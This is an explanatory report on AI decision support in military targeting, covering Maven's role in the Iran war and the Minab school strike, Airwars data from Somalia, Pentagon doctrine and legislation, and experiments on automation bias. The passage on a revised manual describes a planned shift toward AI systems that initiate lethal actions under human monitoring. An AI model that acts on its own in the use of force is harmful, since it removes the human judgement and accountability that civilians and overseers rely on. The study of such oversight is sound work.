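The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a description of Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his account, the system combined information on enemy positions into one picture of the battlefield, identified the American unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action that included the munitions to use. This description, Manson's reporting and accounts of the Minab investigation together give a rough outline of the process.

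| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Merges feeds from satellites, drones, radar and communications | Analysts maintain the underlying databases | Their own records, which may never reach Maven |
| Detecting | Marks objects and points of interest | A targeter accepts or rejects potential targets | The item on the screen, with little explanation of why the software marked it |
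| Preparing | Helps to assemble a target list in minutes instead of hours | Staff check that each target suits the aims of the operation | Intelligence from the connected databases, however old |
| Matching | Proposes a unit, a munition and a line of attack | Planners choose a course of action | The options that the software generated |
| Approving | Presents the plan | A commander approves or refuses the strike | The finished plan; how much raw intelligence comes with it is not public |

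A detection can simply flag an object, but a proposed target or weapon is a recommendation. People act at every step, but each relies on the earlier steps. A commander who receives a well-prepared file on a wrongly labelled building has no particular reason to suspect an error.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's example of the second step. An Army artillery targeter was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why it had flagged them.

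This may well be automation bias, but it is one person's experience, and Manson does not report how many of the accepted items were wrong. Accepting an item at this step doesn't launch anything, since planners and a commander still have to act, but it becomes dangerous if they assume that the targeter has already checked the item. Unlike the nuclear-test organisation, the Pentagon has not published how often people reject the software's output.

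### Processed, recommended and struck

Three numbers from the Iran war are easy to confuse because all are close to 1,000. According to GZERO Media, Maven had the capacity to process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. Those models include Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. Central Command said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

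| What the figure counts | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Processed per day, before language models (capacity) | about 1,000 |
| Processed per day, with language models (capacity) | 5,000 |
| Suggested by Claude on the first day | roughly 1,000 |
| Struck in the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 |
| Struck by 11 March, the twelfth day | 5,500 |
| Struck by early April | more than 12,000 |

The figure for 11 March comes from a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Manson gave the one for April.

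No published list shows how far the targets Claude suggested overlap with those the military struck, so we can't conclude that the military struck everything Claude suggested. Manson also cautions that AI may not have been the reason for the first day's pace. It is also disputable whether Claude "suggested" targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Whether a point of interest is a flag or a recommendation depends on what staff do with it next, which isn't publicly known.

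Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, drawing up target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work took minutes with Maven. That work included assessing each target against the aims of the operation. This is better evidence of haste than dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes, which gives 86 seconds per target. That figure doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people work in parallel and staff had prepared targets before the war began.

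Processing capacity also doesn't seem to have limited the campaign. American forces struck an average of about 460 targets a day up to 11 March, less than a tenth of what Maven could process. In principle, they could have used some of the time Maven saved for checking.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting say it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, is the only attempt so far to test this claim against a long record of strikes. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. It gathers reports from local communities, aid groups and other sources. Because its sources often disagree, it records a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths.

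The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The third row below is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
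| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven to one in five, is uncertain. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

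Looser rules for strikes are also an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this ended a "near-certainty standard" for strikes and "made a huge difference" to civilian casualties. According to The Nation, commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. One would expect this change to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI.

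The rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would better separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, but with even fewer strikes. The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that didn't, but the Pentagon classifies that information. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role from so few known cases is nearly impossible.

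Airwars's broad criteria help it catch covert American strikes, but an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online warns that they can also lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. The military's own figures are no more reliable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports the military's claim that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. By February 2020, the military had acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Airwars put the total since 2007 at between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

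Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm, is sound. But the data can't show that it increased harm or rule out a modest benefit hidden by the looser rules. The military could do a better analysis with its own records, but if those records show almost no civilian deaths, it has nothing to compare.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

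The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former American officials. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base by about 2017, and painted play areas and a football pitch the next year. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Staff reviewed the building again in later years and still didn't update the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

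Just Security reports that officers at Central Command then drew up the strike coordinates from the outdated entry without checking it against current images or intelligence. The school was not hard to identify because it had its own website, which Reuters found, according to Air Force Times.

The United States has published no findings. A Pentagon investigation began in March and had been nearly complete for months by October, when officials told Bloomberg that the department planned to hold the report until at least after the November elections. In July, the Associated Press found that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The main published finding comes from a UN-backed mission, which saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had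 committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the mission's finding.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The answer is not publicly known. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. The building was among the possible targets because of an outdated entry in a database that people maintained.

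Bloomberg's sources describe a different role for AI. They say investigators found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. If so, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, though Maven may not have been checking for such problems. This account comes from anonymous officials describing unpublished findings, and until the Pentagon releases the text, outsiders can't tell how much weight investigators gave to overreliance on Maven.

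Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. That may settle the contractual question, but it leaves a gap in responsibility much like the one between SCHUFA and the banks. Palantir didn't promise that its software would check the data, users thought the software did, and apparently nobody corrected them.

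Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that specialists can compare old and new satellite images for changes, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to. Without such a comparison, human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements.

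Both views are compatible with the known facts. A slower process might not have saved the school, because unhurried reviews before the war had also missed the error, but a different kind of check might have. The Pentagon has specialist teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, but it had cut their staff, and according to Zee News, none of their members reviewed the Minab site.

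### What automation could improve

The argument for speed is partly about protecting civilians. A missile launcher may drive away while staff are still preparing the file, and a strike on its old position would hit whoever is there now. Central Command says AI has shortened processes that took hours or days, sometimes to seconds. Manson also describes officers in Iraq and Afghanistan who were frustrated that they had enormous firepower but could not always direct it at the right place. The Barisha case shows that software can detect what trained observers overlook, which could help to protect a passer-by as easily as to kill one.

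Speed is of little use against an error like Minab's, where the label had been wrong for about nine years, but automated checking could be very useful. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. If such a check had flagged one target in 50, staff would have had only about 20 sites to re-examine before the first day's 1,000 strikes. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the functions said they had already found some anomalies.

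These checks use AI to flag possible problems, the role in which its errors do the least harm. A false alarm about a school delays one strike. But staff may dangerously treat every target without an alarm as verified, as some reportedly did with Maven before Minab. Agreement among many data feeds isn't reassuring either if they all copy the same old entry. The people who plan and approve the attack keep the legal duty to verify a target, regardless of the software's output.

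### A human "always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked in June 2026 about its plans for AI, the Pentagon said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Nothing known about Minab contradicts this. But the statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical, and it is compatible with software that finds the target, proposes the weapon and leaves a commander to approve the result.

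The Pentagon's own doctrine now includes plans for moving beyond that arrangement. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised manual on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg read the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 on the scale devised for undersea robots, after which the system goes ahead even if the operator fails to respond. The manual adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

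The manual also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for the effects of their attacks and for obeying the law of war. It acknowledges that depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The chapter shows that the department doesn't regard human initiation as permanent, but because it concerns the future, it doesn't show that the Pentagon's statement about current practice is false. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over this issue because the company insisted that the technology isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

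Critics still doubt that approval amounts to control. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that compressing the process makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

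Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. These questions suit Maven better than the usual argument about autonomous weapons, because Maven isn't autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. An audit could still establish what each person at Central Command saw before the missiles were launched.

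### Directive 3000.09 and Congress

The main American policy on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it has never clearly defined. Tan (2026) adds, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Because the directive concerns weapons, it probably doesn't cover a platform such as Maven that only recommends what to attack.

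NSPM-11, the president's memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update this policy. Oliverio's report on the hearing two weeks later still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force, and no revised version had become public by early December.

Congress might put some of these requirements into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would oblige the Pentagon to ensure appropriate human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Under the draft, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses.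 The only decision the draft expressly bars AI from making is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Otherwise it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The record-keeping rule could matter more than the language about judgement, because it would let investigators see why a site became a target and who looked at it. Its value would depend partly on testing, which the draft assigns to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version of the bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release.

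None of this was law by mid-November, when Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Without waiting for that text, the Pentagon set out steps to establish a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 in a memo published on 3 December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

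## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct the machine

Accounts of an American targeter clicking "accept" or an Israeli officer spending 20 seconds on a name describe hurried approval, but outsiders can't tell how many errors those people missed because they don't know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters choose when the advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow bad advice (automation bias) and how often they reject good advice (algorithm aversion).

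### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took an aircraft identification test (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The director of a compulsory course had emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and, like the cadets, had attended university.

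Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

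Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
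| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The figures in the fourth row are more useful because they cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The experiment doesn't give a usable rate of algorithm aversion, which is what Kahn and colleagues call the last row. The numbers don't support their conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 44% of all rounds would mean rejecting almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the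 AI, and they probably account for most of the cadets' apparent rejections.

The public's practice score of 52% is also barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible even when the advice was wrong. But the gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, while for the public the two rates were almost identical. It made little difference to either group whether the adviser was a person or an AI. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and don't explain the discrepancy.)

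Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the better result. The cadets knew more about AI, more of them studied technical subjects, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not detect the other kind, failing to act because the machine gave no warning, which investigators reportedly found among Maven's users after the Minab strike. It also could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures call for more trust in a tool than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow however good the soldiers' judgement is.

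### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

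The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a brief introduction to AI could make novices more likely to trust its advice until further training makes them more careful.

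Less switching is not necessarily better, though, because half the advice was right. Stronger evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. When the algorithm's advice could correct their wrong first answers, their accuracy was about 50% among those with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with a lot. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully.

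### Experienced reviewers

Experienced professionals are less likely to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

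Few useful tools are wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't transfer directly to an intelligence agency. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agency that improves its model therefore can't assume its reviewers will stay as alert.

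Fingerprint examiners show a similar weakness. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a study in which researchers secretly shuffled the ranked lists from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Experiments on serving intelligence, police or border staff are scarce, and often don't test whether staff correct a machine's output. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. The analysts were right 72% of the time, and a 30-minute lesson raised this by 9 percentage points, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for AI-generated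 ones. This is encouraging for training, but the analysts had no machine verdict to accept or overrule.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. In the only directly relevant test it cites, which had a sample of ten, expert reviewers accepted fake reports on cyber threats as often as real ones. Evidence from courts is also limited. According to *Man and machine* (2026), researchers have reported only one randomised field trial of how AI risk scores affect judges' decisions.

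### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A reviewer can improve on unaided human work and still make the machine's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separated these questions by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in a standard unit, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ typical spread of scores

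with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference. They used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy.

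| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at it can't tell its mistakes from its successes.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, so it might have been a product of older tools. But the loss has since reappeared in a much larger body of work on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* =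 −0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments).

The second comparison rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use. Since models have improved faster than people, newer experiments would more often be ones where the AI is stronger and a human editor does harm.

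### Rejecting good advice

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision. Anyone who always followed the AI would have matched its score, so the loss on hotel reviews must come from people departing from the AI's answer. For every 100 reviews, their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones by four. The worry that reviewers reject good advice is therefore well founded wherever the machine is clearly better at the task.

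*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a research review for France's data protection authority, describes experiments in which people predicted which songs would succeed and could rely on an algorithm or a human forecaster. After watching the algorithm make mistakes, they tended to choose the human, even though the human's error rate was up to twice as high. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

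Rejecting a machine's correct output can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Barot describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictional psychiatric patients. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendations did about as well overall as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the algorithm alone. But when the algorithm was wrong, the clinicians who saw its recommendations did worse than the others. They had followed some wrong recommendations and ignored some correct ones. A moderate override rate can therefore hide both kinds of error, so an agency needs to know which overrides were correct.

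### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before seeing the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and rated defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

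| Correct judgements | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong, answer with the AI's verdict on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right, own judgement correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People judged much better before they had seen the wrong verdict, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it, and the remaining difference in the second row could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's verdict outright, while 67 chose "medium". In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues made the cases so clear that nobody should have needed help. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who saw its verdict first still rated guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 among those who judged first.

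The main drawbacks are that reviewers need more time, since they must work through every case without help, and that they are less accurate when the machine is right, as the table's last row shows. An agency could avoid the loss of accuracy by recording the reviewer's first judgement and sending only the cases where it differs from the machine's for further study. It should not rely on the reviewer's final answer alone, because by then the machine has influenced it.

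This design also works poorly for flags. An analyst opening a queue of flagged satellite images knows the machine classified each one as suspicious, even if the screen hides the score. To judge without that hint, the analyst would need a queue that also contained unflagged images.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Designers can also give reviewers the information behind a result and let them draw the conclusion. In face recognition, reviewers could see a similarity score instead of the word "match". Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Participants decided whether two photos showed the same person, and in 90% of pairs the photos did. Participants were equally accurate with either display, but those who saw only a verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult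 pairs. The software judged every pair correctly, and no participant did as well.

A confidence score can still sway reviewers somewhat, as a verdict would. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a criminal's photo beside three lookalikes, all presumably innocent, and randomly assigned the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the face with the highest score looked most like the criminal. The scores didn't affect whom they chose as the criminal, but about 74% chose someone, although the right answer was "none of them". In a second task, they most often chose whichever man had been randomly labelled a past offender. Showing a criminal record beside each photo in a face search may therefore do more harm than showing confidence scores.

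Screen layout matters too. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 50-face candidate lists that Italian police use. The 180 untrained participants made fewer false identifications when the screen showed many faces together than when it showed four or one at a time. Layouts are easy to change, but the result may not hold for officers who work with both photos in view, because participants had to remember the target face, though they could call it up for comparison.

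Experiments on giving people explanations of the AI's output have had mixed results. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations also take time to read, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make that answer harder to reject.

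### Test cases, feedback and second reviewers

Planted test cases can show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays. An intelligence agency could insert wrong machine outputs into each analyst's queue, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the radiologists, and count how many the analyst catches. That count would measure oversight directly, unlike an override rate.

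Testing reviewers with planted errors takes a fair amount of work. If an analyst catches 15 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing those 30 cases would take ten hours. The agency must also keep the planted errors out of real decisions and avoid planting so many that reviewers become more suspicious than usual.

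Planted cases may be most valuable because they let a supervisor tell reviewers immediately what they missed. The truth about a real case may take years to emerge, if it emerges at all. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that people and AI tended to do better together when participants learned the outcomes. This evidence is tentative because few researchers have deliberately varied feedback. Warnings take less effort, and the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that they reduce how much people absorb an AI's biases.

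The EU's AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two people's mistakes are. Suppose that each reviewer misses 40% of the machine's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4). If the same image or machine verdict misleads them both, the figure stays near 40%, and the agency has doubled its labour with little benefit. The experiments above tested people working alone, so they don't show which outcome is more likely. Hiding the machine's verdict from at least one reviewer should help keep their mistakes independent.

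Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having both check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

### When the forecasters tie

Intelligence analysts often have to predict events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives people and AI the same questions and scores their predictions once the outcomes are known. In its 2026 comparisons, AI caught up with professional forecasters.

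A tie doesn't make human forecasters redundant, because the two sides may be wrong about different things. If two forecasts are equally accurate on average and neither leans consistently one way, then

squared error of their average = squared error of each × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the squared error by 20%. At 1, it achieves nothing. People can therefore still add accuracy, but the formula describes an average of independent forecasts. An analyst who reads the bot's forecast first and then adjusts it is no longer independent, and one with a veto may simply replace a good forecast with a worse one.

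The Metaculus results are also weak evidence about much of an analyst's work, because the platform's questions have clear answers that everyone eventually learns. An analyst judging why a government moved its missiles may have secret information that no bot has, and may never find out who was right.

Accuracy is only one reason for human review. A traveller stopped by officers, or the family of someone killed in a strike, is owed an explanation from an identifiable person, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. But accountability doesn't require that person to check every output. Someone can answer for a system by testing it, setting its threshold, hearing appeals and stopping it when it fails. Where case-by-case review lowers accuracy, an agency that insists on it for accountability should find out how many extra errors it is accepting.

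The two reasons also affect each other. Barot notes that people follow algorithms more closely when they have very little time, and that disagreeing can seem risky to a reviewer when responsibility for the decision rests with the algorithm. An analyst who can be punished for a wrong override, but never for approving a wrong output, has a strong incentive to approve.

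## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to place a tool

Nearly every operator describes its tool modestly, whatever staff then do with the output.

| Tool | Stated role | Actual role | What reviewers could check | Time for review | Error figure | Who answered for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-test event list | List for analysts to correct | Flag | The original recordings | Days | About 50% of automatic events miss the reviewed bulletin | The data centre for its bulletins, governments for their judgements |
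| EU passenger screening | Flag | Flag | Identity details and bookings | A day or two at most before departure | Reviewers discarded 81% of hits in 2019 | Passenger units, subject to the courts |
| SCHUFA credit score | Information for lenders | Decision, if lenders draw strongly on it | The score, but generally not its calculation | Unknown | Unknown | Neither company fully, before the 2023 ruling |
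| ELITE | Address extraction | Prioritisation aid for people and places | Other records, or the address itself | Unknown | None published | ICE, in court, for arrests but not for leads |
| NGA's machine-made reports | Labelled machine product | Depends on the reader | The image, usually through an analyst | Unknown | None published | Unclear |
| Detroit face search | Investigative lead | Starting point for an arrest with no independent evidence | Evidence unrelated to the video | Ten months from search to arrest | 96% wrong if used alone, by the police chief's estimate | The city, in a settlement |
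| Mobile Fortify | "Possible matches" | "Definitive" finding, by Thompson's account | Documents and fingerprints | Moments, on the street | None published | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Lavender | Database for analysts | Determination, by the officers' account | Often only the target's sex | About 20 seconds, for one officer | 10% in a sample, by the officers' account | No senior officer tried by August 2026 |
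| Maven | Decision support | Flags and recommendations, some accepted with little checking | The item on screen and connected databases | Unknown | None published | Nobody publicly, for Minab |

Only NGA openly labels an output as machine-generated. The nuclear-test analysts and the passenger units have the best record of overruling software, and their organizations are also the only ones that publish how often reviewers overrule it. An agency whose reviewers approve everything has little reason to publish that rate, so the unpublished rates are probably lower.

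### Signs that a flag has become a determination

A flag can turn into a determination without any change to the software or the manual. The easiest sign to measure is that reviewers almost never disagree with the output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

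How often to expect reviewers to disagree with a tool depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers reject only 1% of its output, they let through at least 19 errors in every 100 cases.

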